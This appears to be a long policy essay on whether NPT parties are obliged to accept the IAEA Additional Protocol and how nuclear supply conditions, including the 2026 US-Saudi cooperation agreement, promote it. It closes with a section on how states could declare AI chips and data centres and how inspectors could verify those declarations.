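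It is difficult to derive a duty from that. The best support in the treaty's text is a phrase in Article III.1 that ties each state's agreement to "the Agency's safeguards system". In 1968 that system consisted of rules for individual facilities. The IAEA wrote the comprehensive model in 1971, and the parties accepted it as what Article III required. If the phrase could cover that later text, it could arguably cover the 1997 Additional Protocol too.

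The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024) relies on much the same idea. Despite the group's name, eleven members backed the paper, including Australia, Canada and Sweden. They call the protocol an "integral part of the IAEA safeguards system" and want the treaty's parties to affirm that the agreement and the protocol together are the "current verification standard pursuant to article III (1)". In the EEAS text of its statement to the IAEA's Board in June 2026, the European Union used almost the same words, but introduced them with "For the EU".

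Even the Vienna Group's paper treats the two instruments differently. It urges states without a comprehensive agreement to "fulfil their obligations". It also urges states without a protocol to conclude one "without further delay", but does not call this an obligation in that recommendation.

### What the treaty leaves to each state

The simplest objection to treating the Additional Protocol as an obligation is that Article III doesn't mention a protocol. It requires an agreement "to be negotiated and concluded" with the IAEA, and Brazil has one. In September 1999 the IAEA's Board accepted that this agreement met Brazil's duty under Article III. The Board had approved the model protocol more than two years earlier but did not make it a condition.

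The treaty's timetable is also hard to apply to the protocol. Article III.4 gives a state 18 months from the start of talks to bring its safeguards agreement into force. For the original parties, that period ended in 1972 at the latest, 25 years before the protocol existed. If they are obliged to adopt a protocol, the treaty sets no deadline for doing so.

Opponents also argue that a later instrument binds only the states that accept it. That is correct, but a treaty can oblige its members to accept another instrument. The NPT does this with comprehensive safeguards agreements, which bind a state only once it accepts them. Opponents therefore need to show that the NPT creates no such duty for the Additional Protocol, and the treaty's text and the Board's decision on Brazil are stronger support for that than the general rule about consent.

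Many governments put more weight on disarmament. Hibbs (2012) reports in *The Unspectacular Future of the IAEA Additional Protocol* that a vocal group of developing countries refuses any new non-proliferation burden while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. These countries also say they have received too little of the nuclear technology the treaty promised them.

The nuclear powers have given them grounds for this complaint. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the conference's draft outcome. Afterwards, Ireland said on behalf of itself, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa that they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear powers.

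The complaint is a weak legal defence. Article III does not make safeguards conditional on disarmament, so if members owed the protocol, the nuclear powers' failings would not excuse them from it. The complaint is a better reason to decline something voluntary, but using it that way assumes that the protocol is voluntary. Countries that make the complaint do not always refuse the protocol. Of the six countries behind the 2026 statement, only Brazil and Egypt have no protocol in force.

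Even if these objections hold, a state with a comprehensive agreement still has a narrower duty, because the agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, including any the state has failed to declare. Brazil may decline the protocol, but it can't lawfully claim that undeclared material is outside the IAEA's authority. If inspectors had a serious question about such material, they could still ask for a special inspection.

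### What the review conferences agreed

The treaty's review conferences adopt documents by consensus. These documents do not amend the treaty, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a later agreement between the parties about what a treaty means counts in interpreting it. Diplomats therefore argue over single words in the documents.

In 2000 the Netherlands and Sweden proposed making the protocol a requirement. Hibbs records that other states told them this was premature.

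Following an IAEA resolution of the previous year, the 2010 conference described the measures in the comprehensive agreement and the Additional Protocol as "the enhanced verification standard". It encouraged states to conclude protocols "as soon as possible" and confirmed that a protocol is legally binding once in force. The word "enhanced" allows for an ordinary standard that a state may lawfully keep to. The EU instead calls the two together the "current" standard, which implies that the comprehensive agreement alone is out of date.

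The conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document, so the question came up again in 2026. *NPT 2026 DRAFT OUTCOME DOCUMENT*, an unofficial comparison that an anonymous user posted online, shows the changes between the 6 May and 13 May drafts. If its quotations are accurate, the first draft called concluding a protocol a "sovereign decision" and the second added "voluntary". Both kept the word "enhanced" and applied it only to states that already had a protocol in force.

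By contrast, the drafters strengthened the wording on comprehensive agreements. The first draft described these as concluded "pursuant to" Article III, and the second as "legally required" under it. Within a week, the text distinguished more sharply between the agreement that members must conclude and the protocol that they may choose to adopt.

None of this wording took effect. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not put a document forward. A dispute over Iran did the most to prevent agreement. Flatoff and Kimball report that the United States insisted on a passage saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", and that Iran refused. The protocol does not seem to have been a major cause of the failure.

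*The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that a review conference last agreed on a substantive outcome in 2010 and that the next conference will not meet until 2031. The parties' latest joint statement on the protocol, which encourages states to accept it, will therefore stand for at least 21 years. Supporters of an obligation need an agreed text that goes further, and the 2026 drafts suggest they were not close to getting one.

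### From 99 states to 140

Supporters have done better at persuading states individually. The table shows how many states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force. The figures for 2010 to 2020 come from counting backwards through the entry-into-force dates in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

| Date | States with both instruments in force |
|---|---|
| End of 2010 | 99 |
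| End of 2015 | 121 |
| End of 2020 | 130 |
| End of 2024 | 137 |
| Mid-2025 | 138 |
| June 2026 | 140 |

The treaty has 186 non-nuclear-weapon parties, counting North Korea. Three-quarters of them, 140 states, have brought an Additional Protocol into force, most recently Guinea and Somalia. All but one of the 186 have brought a comprehensive safeguards agreement into force.

The group grew by more than four states a year between 2010 and 2015, but has grown by fewer than two a year since. The newer members also have less to inspect. None of the 19 states added since the end of 2015 has a nuclear power reactor, while those added in 2011 and 2012 included Mexico, which has two, and Namibia, which then produced about a tenth of the world's uranium.

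This partly reflects a choice by the IAEA. Hibbs writes that by 2012 the agency was concentrating on countries with little nuclear activity, because it saw no prospect of persuading the more advanced holdouts. It found that some of the governments it was concentrating on had no objection to the protocol but knew little about it.

### Who stays out, and why

Of the 46 parties without a protocol in force in June 2026, eleven had signed one by the end of 2024. Some signed long ago. Belarus, for example, signed in November 2005 and has since opened a nuclear power station without bringing its protocol into force.

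Most of the 46 have little or no nuclear industry. Among the non-nuclear-weapon parties with working power reactors, only Argentina, Belarus, Brazil and Iran lack a protocol in force. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela have no operating power reactors, but they have other nuclear activities or plans. None of these four had signed a protocol by the end of 2024, and neither had North Korea, which expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009.

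Their reasons differ:

- Brazil objects to taking on more duties while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals.
- Argentina has been unwilling to sign without Brazil. Hibbs reports that Argentine officials privately told other governments that Brazil's resistance troubled them, because the two countries' joint inspectorate, ABACC, has no right to short-notice inspections.
- Some diplomats describe Egypt as opposed in principle to any further verification commitment. At other times Egyptian officials have said that Israel must disarm first, and Syrian officials have said the same.
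- Venezuela has argued, along with Cuba, for a balance between the treaty's duties and its rights.

Egypt's argument about Israel is the hardest to answer, because Israel is outside the NPT and accepts only limited inspections. But an Additional Protocol in Egypt would mainly give its other neighbours more assurance, and Egypt's refusal to accept one has put little visible pressure on Israel.

Developing countries also often act differently from the position diplomats take on their behalf. By 2012, 75 members of the Non-Aligned Movement had concluded an Additional Protocol, and most of those protocols were in force. Cuba's took effect in 2004, even though Cuba was among the states defending the right to refuse one.

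Hibbs thought some holdouts might change their minds only under new leaders, and named Egypt and Syria as possible cases. Governments have since fallen in both countries, but neither had signed an Additional Protocol by mid-2025. None of the six states he listed in 2012 as having significant nuclear activities and no protocol (Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Syria and Venezuela) has brought one into force.

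### Can the practice of 140 states bind the rest?

Widespread practice can create law in two ways, and the protocol fits neither well.

The parties' practice can show how they understand their treaty, but only if it reflects agreement among them. States with an Additional Protocol have shown that they are willing to accept one. Brazil and Egypt have said for years that they do not owe one, and the only text that all the parties have agreed on supports their position.

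Practice can also become customary law, which binds even states that signed nothing, but only if states follow the practice because they believe the law requires it. States seem to conclude additional protocols for a different reason. John Carlson, Australia's former safeguards chief, told Hibbs that states want assurance about their neighbours' nuclear programmes and want to offer the same assurance about their own, which is sensible self-interest. Even where a custom does form, a state that objected openly and consistently while it was forming is generally exempt.

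Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, treats the protocol as desirable rather than compulsory. Saudi Arabia has not signed one, and its planned nuclear deal with the United States would allow inspections at two or 24 hours' notice only at declared sites. In November 2026 Grossi said that the protocol is "considered by many as the standard" but called the Saudi terms "a very satisfactory outcome", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. He was running for UN secretary-general and needed the United States at least to accept his candidacy, so he had a reason to be polite about the deal. Still, he could hardly have said this about a country that had refused a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

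The protocol is better described as a strong political norm, especially among countries with nuclear industries. A state outside it has to keep explaining why it hasn't joined, and it can't receive the IAEA's broader conclusion. Hibbs hoped that once nearly every other state had joined, diplomatic pressure would persuade the last few. The number of states with a safeguards agreement but no protocol in force fell from 66 in April 2012 to 47 in mid-2025. So far, the norm has brought in only states that had no strong objection.

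According to Hibbs, officials of objecting countries argue against a legal requirement on the grounds that resentful governments would not implement a protocol forced on them, which would damage its credibility. He rejects this because the Board could find a state in non-compliance with a protocol just as it can with a comprehensive agreement. He is right about the Board's powers, but a finding of non-compliance does not give inspectors access, and the officials' worry about unwilling governments is reasonable.

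### Iran's acceptance without ratification

Iran signed its protocol on 18 December 2003 but has never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, and again from 16 January 2016, as part of its nuclear deal with the major powers, until it stopped on 23 February 2021. In total, Iran has applied the protocol for about seven of the 23 years since it signed.

Iran's legal obligations differed between the two periods. Hibbs writes that Iran took on no legal obligation in 2003, so the agency relied on informal "transparency visits", which worked less well because they depended on Iran's goodwill. In 2016 Iran used Article 17(b) of the protocol, which lets a state apply the protocol provisionally before it enters into force. This gave the agency a firmer basis for insisting on access, which it did in 2020 when Iran kept inspectors away from two sites.

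Iran kept applying the protocol provisionally for almost three years after the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018. But Iran had tied its acceptance to the deal, and it stopped applying the protocol as the deal collapsed, when other governments had more reason to want inspectors there.

Iran stopped applying the protocol on the same day as modified Code 3.1, the early-design rule that belongs to its comprehensive agreement. In a November 2025 report, the IAEA calls the decision on Code 3.1 contrary to Iran's legal obligations, but its note on the protocol gives only the date Iran stopped applying it.

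Ratifying the protocol would not have guaranteed access. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025 although its comprehensive agreement was in force. But an agreement in force gives other governments legal grounds to object when Iran stops cooperating. The agency insists that Iran can't suspend the comprehensive agreement under any circumstances, and the Board can find Iran in breach. To end the agreement lawfully, Iran would have to leave the NPT, which its members of parliament were debating in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

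According to the unofficial comparison of the 2026 drafts, both encouraged other states to apply their additional protocols provisionally until they enter into force. This would get inspectors in sooner, particularly where a parliament is slow to ratify. But neither passage set a date for ratification, so a government can apply its protocol provisionally for years and then stop applying it when relations worsen.

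## The Additional Protocol as a condition of nuclear supply

Brazil can decline the Additional Protocol without breaking the NPT, but no treaty obliges another country to sell Brazil an enrichment plant. Governments license what their companies export, so they can set conditions for buyers that the treaty doesn't. In 2011 the main nuclear exporters agreed to ask for the protocol before selling the two most sensitive technologies, enrichment and reprocessing. They have never agreed to do the same for ordinary power reactors. The United States asked for the protocol on its own in a 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates, but left it out of the agreement it signed with Saudi Arabia in July 2026.

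### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. According to the Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026), the test helped prompt exporters to set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group now has 48 members, including the United States, Russia, China, France and South Korea.

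The members agree on guidelines by consensus, so a single government can delay a tighter rule for years. Each government then applies the guidelines when it licenses its own exports, but they are not legally binding, and the group has no inspectors or penalties. A government can therefore ignore a rule by issuing a licence that breaks it.

Under the first guidelines, published in 1978, members required safeguards only on the goods they sold and the nuclear material produced with them. A buyer could therefore accept inspectors at an imported reactor but have none at one it built itself. In April 1992, the year after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme, the members closed this gap by agreeing to sell reactors and nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it had IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material.

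The NPT's parties endorsed the same condition for new supply contracts at their 1995 conference, after the sellers had already made it their rule. Supporters of the Additional Protocol hoped that roughly the same thing would happen again.

### Seven years of talks on enrichment and reprocessing

The guidelines originally asked suppliers only to "exercise restraint" in supplying enrichment and reprocessing technology. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that the group refuse to sell this technology to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. He also proposed that, from 2005, only states that had signed an Additional Protocol be allowed to import equipment for any civil nuclear programme.

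Neither proposal lasted in its original form. Many members disliked a permanent division between countries that could enrich and countries that could not, and by late 2008 they were working on a list of criteria for buyers instead. The protocol was one of the criteria, but only for enrichment and reprocessing.

Argentina and Brazil objected to that criterion because neither had an Additional Protocol. According to Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, Brazil complained about disarmament and argued for relying on ABACC, its joint inspectorate with Argentina. It also argued that the protocol would be costly and would hold back its nuclear industry with new regulations.

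South Africa and Turkey already had protocols in force, so their complaints were different. South Africa was considering enriching its own uranium again and did not want new rules to restrict its access to the technology. Turkey objected mainly to subjective criteria, such as whether a sale might upset the stability of the buyer's region. A supplier could have used that test to refuse almost any country near the Middle East, however good its record.

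All four countries belonged to the group, so possible buyers could veto the terms of sale. This slowed the talks, but it also meant that some of the countries the result was most likely to affect had agreed to it.

### What the 2011 text allows

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which then had 46 members, agreed on a new paragraph 6(c) in June 2011 at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. It says that a supplier should approve a sale only if the buyer has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. It makes an exception for a buyer that, "pending this, is implementing appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA". Those agreements must include "a regional accounting and control arrangement for nuclear materials" and have the approval of the IAEA's Board.

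In practice the alternative is for Argentina and Brazil. Euratom is also a regional arrangement, but its members already have protocols.

Brazil's foreign ministry called the text an alternative to the protocol. Jonas and colleagues disagree, arguing that the members never accepted ABACC as equal to the protocol. Their view carries some weight because Goorevich, one of the colleagues, chaired the group's consultative body. The members were comfortable with Argentina and Brazil because both already had the technology and a long record without problems, and they might not extend the same trust to a new regional arrangement elsewhere.

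The wording supports Jonas and colleagues, because "pending this" would be an odd way to describe a permanent alternative. But the text sets no date by which the protocol must follow. Fifteen years later neither country has one and both still qualify, so for a buyer the temporary exception works much like the permanent one Brazil claims to have won.

### What sellers ask for today

The group's guidelines still require only comprehensive safeguards for an ordinary reactor and its fuel. Russia has supplied power reactors to Iran and Belarus and is building four in Egypt, and none of the three countries has a protocol in force. A government can therefore buy a power reactor from at least one experienced supplier without accepting the protocol.

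Some exporters also ask for an Additional Protocol. Since 2005 Australia has required non-nuclear-weapon states to have one before it will sell them uranium. The United States has long pressed for one, though its law allows exceptions.

Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires a cooperation agreement, or "123 agreement", before American companies can export reactors or fuel. Its nine conditions include comprehensive safeguards for non-nuclear-weapon states and American consent before the buyer enriches or reprocesses the material, but not the Additional Protocol. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns for stricter controls, the United States has rarely concluded such agreements without the protocol. The exceptions were Argentina and Brazil, soon after negotiators finished the model protocol, and India.

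Congress tried to strengthen the practice in a defence law for the 2020 financial year. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026) says that the law bars a president from sending Congress a required assessment of a new agreement if the buyer has not accepted certain international safeguards. But the president can waive the restriction by giving Congress a report, and the Trump administration sent one on Saudi Arabia in November 2025. The law therefore delayed the agreement without determining its terms.

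### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The 2009 agreement with the UAE is the strictest the United States has made. It required the UAE to bring an Additional Protocol into force before American companies could get export licences, and the UAE did so in December 2010. It also lets the United States end cooperation if the UAE enriches uranium or reprocesses fuel. American officials call a promise to forgo both technologies the "gold standard", and members of Congress often include the protocol in that term.

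Successive American governments wanted similar terms from Saudi Arabia. In a non-binding 2008 memorandum, the kingdom said it intended to buy fuel on the world market instead of enriching its own. By 2019 its energy minister wanted "the full cycle", including enrichment. Talks under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden stalled over enrichment and the protocol. As secretary of state, Marco Rubio sent the president a joint memorandum on an agreement that does not require Saudi Arabia to accept the protocol or give up enrichment, although he had co-written a bill as a senator that would have required both.

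The two countries' energy ministers signed that agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026. Its terms differ from the UAE's on almost every point that matters for inspections:

| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | Required before American export licences | Not required |
| Enrichment | The United States may end cooperation if the UAE enriches | Possible up to 5 per cent after a two-year joint study and written consent; up to 20 per cent after a second study |
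| Extra access for inspectors | Any location the protocol covers, including undeclared ones | Only sites of US-Saudi nuclear cooperation |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Under review in Congress |

The United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the protocol. IAEA inspectors would apply it if the agency's Board approves. Within 180 days, Saudi Arabia would have to give the agency a list of "covered sites", a description of each building used for the joint work and a ten-year plan for its nuclear fuel activities. It would update this information every year.

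Inspectors could ask to see any place on a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' notice if they were already on site. They could also take environmental samples there. These notice periods match those for nuclear sites under the Additional Protocol.

Inspectors would have much less access elsewhere in the country. According to the Arms Control Association, they would have no right to visit undeclared locations, and no access to uranium mines and mills that Saudi Arabia runs alone. If a visit to a covered site left a question open, the two governments would "immediately consult" the agency about how to resolve it, but they would not have to let inspectors look anywhere else.

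Suppose Saudi engineers set up a workshop to build centrifuges and test them without uranium, using no American technology. The workshop would not be a covered site, and as long as it held no nuclear material, the comprehensive agreement would not give inspectors routine access to it either. Under the protocol, Saudi Arabia would have to declare the research and the manufacture of the parts, and the agency could ask to visit if it found an inconsistency.

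One reason Saudi officials have given for refusing the protocol is that it could give non-Muslims access to the kingdom's holy sites, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, a collection of views from Columbia University scholars. This looks solvable, since the IAEA could send Muslim inspectors on the rare occasion that it had a question about Mecca or Medina. The objection also does not explain why the agreement should leave out mines and centrifuge workshops elsewhere in the country.

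### "Very satisfactory"?

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has defended the agreement. In The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA set to win more investigative powers into Saudi Arabia's nuclear program* (September 2026), he called the protocol the "ideal setup" but said the agency would get "very, very similar" powers over enrichment, reprocessing and uranium conversion (the step before enrichment). In November he called the inspection terms "very satisfactory" for this agreement and, The Jerusalem Post reports, said Saudi Arabia might accept a protocol in future.

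Grossi's comparison is fair for plants that Saudi Arabia builds with American help, because inspectors would have more access to them than under the comprehensive agreement alone. But the bilateral agreement adds little to inspectors' ability to find undeclared plants, which is the protocol's most important function.

The critics' main worry is a secret programme. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would "follow suit as soon as possible". There is no evidence that the kingdom has broken its NPT promises. Still, the Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) argues that Saudi Arabia could learn things even from an enrichment plant that Americans built and ran, and could later use that knowledge to make weapons material. The United States has never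 supplied enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

One scholar in the Center on Global Energy Policy collection thinks the IAEA's Board should ask whether the agency gains anything by taking part in inspections that are weaker than its own standard and cannot lead to the broader conclusion.

Another contributor is far less worried and notes that the United States keeps an effective veto over enrichment. The agreement gives no advance consent, and the two-year study makes a decision under the current administration unlikely. The contributor also argues that the bilateral text contains the core of the protocol, and that inspections might even improve if other countries without a protocol adopted the same text.

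Supporters also compare the agreement with a Saudi programme built by Russia or China, which would come without American consent rights, while critics compare it with an American agreement that includes the protocol. The supporters' comparison is the right one if Saudi Arabia would never have accepted the protocol, which is quite possible after more than a decade of refusals. Their comparison also depends on Saudi Arabia buying only from the United States and approved partners, because the bilateral safeguards do not cover plants from other suppliers.

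The public text commits Saudi Arabia to using "qualified suppliers", but these can include any company that both governments approve. The full terms are reportedly in a confidential side letter. According to the Arms Control Association, press reports suggest that the letter lets Saudi Arabia use foreign companies if they offer a better deal. If so, the commercial case for the agreement and the case for its inspections are both weaker than they look.

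### Does the agreement break the group's rules?

Signing the agreement does not in itself breach paragraph 6(c), which applies when a supplier authorises a transfer of enrichment or reprocessing technology. The agreement only sets up a study and further talks. If a later administration approved a transfer while Saudi Arabia still had no Additional Protocol, the United States would have to explain how the transfer fitted a rule it had spent seven years promoting.

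The United States could try to rely on paragraph 6(c)'s alternative to an Additional Protocol. The bilateral arrangement would involve the IAEA and have its Board's approval, as the paragraph requires. But Saudi Arabia has no regional arrangement in which a neighbour's inspectors check its nuclear material, and the paragraph's words "pending this" imply that a protocol is on its way. According to the Arms Control Association, the American government's unclassified assessment for Congress does not address the conflict with paragraph 6(c).

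### The review in Congress

President Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026. An agreement that meets all nine legal conditions takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. The president can veto the resolution, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto and block the agreement.

House Democrats introduced a resolution of disapproval in September, and Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced one in October. On 1 December the two senators expected a vote within days. Zengerle (2026) judged in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* that the measure was unlikely to win majorities in both chambers.

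*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), a paper from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, predicted that the agreement would take effect later in December. Because the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, the new Congress could still try to make export licences depend on Saudi Arabia accepting the protocol, as Congress once attached conditions to licences under the American agreement with China. But a new law would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

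The day after announcing the agreement, Trump wrote that it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. AGSI notes that the text contains no such condition. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) reported in September that Saudi Arabia had not responded. Trump was willing to hold up the sale for a diplomatic goal, so he evidently thought the United States had some leverage, but he did not use it to get Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol.

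### How much leverage do sellers have?

The argument for supply conditions is that they give a buyer a practical reason to accept the protocol. An exporter can offer a reactor in return, while a diplomat urging a government to sign has little to offer. The exporter can also insist that the protocol be in force before the first delivery, which avoids a flaw in the NPT, under which states can join before their safeguards agreements are in force.

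The UAE is the best example. It accepted the protocol on time and then built four power reactors. The seller was South Korean, but the design included American technology, so the sale still needed American cooperation. The Congressional Research Service notes that other countries' nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia might need American consent for the same reason. The United States therefore has some influence even over sales that its own companies lose.

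But the UAE was an unusually willing buyer. It had already renounced enrichment and promised to conclude an Additional Protocol in a 2008 policy paper. The American agreement usefully made those promises binding, but it met little resistance. Saudi Arabia did resist, and the seller gave way, so its case is a better test of how much pressure a seller can apply.

Competition is probably one reason. By July 2024 Saudi Arabia had approved bidders from China, France, Russia and South Korea for its first two large reactors. All four countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines don't require them to ask for a protocol before selling a reactor. The Arms Control Association expects American reactors to cost more and take longer to build than Russian or South Korean ones. If the United States also required the protocol, an American company would be offering Saudi Arabia a worse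 deal on price, speed and inspections.

Competition is a much weaker excuse for relaxing the condition on enrichment. Under the guidelines, every member should require the protocol before supplying enrichment technology, and neither Russia nor China has supplied it to Saudi Arabia. They also have a commercial reason not to, because reactor sellers often want to sell the fuel too. If the United States had held to the 2011 rule, it might have lost a reactor contract, but Saudi Arabia would have had no obvious place to buy an enrichment plant.

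Older contracts weaken supply conditions as well. The 1992 rule exempted agreements that members had already made, and Russia used this exemption to build two reactors in India under a 1988 deal. China sold Pakistan more reactors, arguing that they were already covered by an agreement made before China joined the group in 2004. In 2001 Russia also sold India reactor fuel under an exception for urgent safety needs. Most other members objected, but the group could do nothing more.

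Conditions of supply have even less influence on a country that can make the goods itself. Argentina and Brazil could refuse the protocol in 2011 partly because they already knew how to enrich uranium. Saudi Arabia does not. It has uranium ore, but a joint publication of the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency described mining it as "severely uneconomic". The kingdom's dependence on foreign help gives sellers leverage now, but they will lose some of that leverage if they help it learn to enrich. Davenport cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years if the joint study does not support an American-built plant.

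India is the clearest case of an exception for a favoured customer. The 1992 rule denied it most nuclear trade for 16 years, but it still did not accept comprehensive safeguards. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India at the urging of the United States. In return, India put more of its civil reactors under safeguards and accepted a limited version of the Additional Protocol. But the suppliers had shown that a country with a large enough market could hold out until they waived the rule. American companies gained little from the exemption, and by September 2026 none had sold India a reactor.

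Each exception also makes the next one easier to defend. The Arms Control Association warns that if the United States departs from the 2011 guidelines for Saudi Arabia, other suppliers may do the same for countries hostile to the United States. It also doubts that Iran will accept the protocol if Saudi Arabia does not have to. Iran would cite the Saudi exception, though it has many other reasons to refuse.

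Sellers lose most of their leverage once they have delivered. If Saudi Arabia broke the agreement, the United States could stop cooperating and demand its equipment back. A scholar at the Center on Global Energy Policy doubts that such a demand would work, because dismantling a working reactor or removing its used fuel would be impractical without the owner's help. Threatening to stop supplying fuel and spare parts is more realistic, though the threat is weaker if another country can provide them.

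An Additional Protocol is more durable than a supplier's leverage because the buyer concludes it with the IAEA, not with the exporter. For example, the UAE's 2009 agreement with the United States entitles it to terms "no less favorable" than those the United States gives other countries in the Middle East. If the Saudi agreement takes effect, the UAE can ask to renegotiate its own, and its promise not to enrich uranium would be an obvious subject. But its Additional Protocol would stay in force whatever the United States agreed to.

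## What a state could declare about AI computing power, and how it could be checked

A body that wanted to check AI development would need something to count, as the IAEA counts uranium and plutonium. Most proposals use computing power, or "compute". Companies train the most capable AI models by running thousands of specialised chips together for months, in data centres that need a great deal of electricity and cooling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that outsiders can therefore detect and measure compute, and exporters can withhold it.

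Few companies can make leading AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, produces almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A state can mine uranium at home, but Koopmanschap and Barten judge in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that nobody can currently build a secret factory for these chips.

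Counting chips works better than the alternatives. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that they are easy to hide, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The *Summary* (2026) by MIRI, an American AI safety institute, argues against counting only data centres, because many of them do no AI training and the supply of chips is easier to secure.

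### What the declaration could contain

In a compute declaration, a state would report the AI chips, data centres or large training runs under its jurisdiction. Companies would probably send the figures to their government, which would pass them on to the AI body, much as nuclear plant operators report through their governments under safeguards.

| Item | What the state could report | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
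|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Number and type of AI chips, ideally with serial numbers | The initial report on all nuclear material |
| Transfers | Chips bought, sold, moved or scrapped | Monthly reports of changes in stocks |
| Sites | Location and layout of each large data centre | Design information, and site maps under the Additional Protocol |
| Owners | Who owns the chips and who rents them | Only a loose one, since safeguards follow the material whoever owns it |
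| Power capacity | Megawatts that each site can draw | A plant's stated capacity |
| Large training runs | Dates, chips used and total operations | A reactor's operating records |

Baker and colleagues would have companies declare both the chips they own and how they use them. Use is by far the most sensitive item, because a full account of it would include training data, code and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A list of sites would be much less useful to a competitor. An enemy could use the list to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

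Governments already collect some of this information. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required companies to report large training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Ansari found in April 2026 that all three approaches depended on companies' own figures, with no independent technical check.

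American export rules come closer to requiring a chip inventory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a special authorisation for data centres abroad. Its holders must keep inventory logs and report to the US government twice a year.

Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework to work out what inspectors would have to check: whether the declared work happened as described and followed the rules, whether the declared chips were also used for anything else, and whether the state had chips it never declared. A government that wanted to cheat would do so in whichever way was hardest to detect, so strong checks on declared training runs would be of little use if it could easily hide chips.

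### Do the chips add up?

Inspectors could start by comparing the number of chips that manufacturers have sold with the number at declared sites. The gap could be large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so an inspectorate with access to company records should do much better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for.

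Chips are hard to trace through sales records, partly because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Inspectors could track each new chip from the factory, but chips that already exist when an agreement starts would be harder to account for. Existing stock is also the weakness of a nuclear initial report.

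Inspectors can then visit the sites. They would have one advantage over nuclear inspectors, because chips are separate objects with serial numbers and, unlike nuclear material, do not get stuck in pipes. Suppose a state declares a million chips but has secretly moved 30,000 of them elsewhere. Each chip that inspectors choose at random from the list has a 97 per cent chance of being in place. If they check 100 chips, the chance that all are in place is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so they would expose the fraud about 19 times out of 20.

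This assumes that inspectors can recognise a fake. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers to replace equipment that had already gone to China, and one defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Because stickers can be copied, Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming a chip's identity with a secret key inside it, while the chip is switched on.

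Physical inspection is ready to use. Wasil and colleagues' *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), an early survey, said inspections needed some more research but no technical breakthrough. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further, saying inspections could start immediately if states gave inspectors access.

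Cheaper versions are less proven. Inspectors could direct a live video tour, though the operator might use AI to fake the footage. They could also demand that the owner send a particular chip to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Nobody yet enforces export controls this way, but sending a chip should not disrupt a data centre much, because operators already remove chips that fail.

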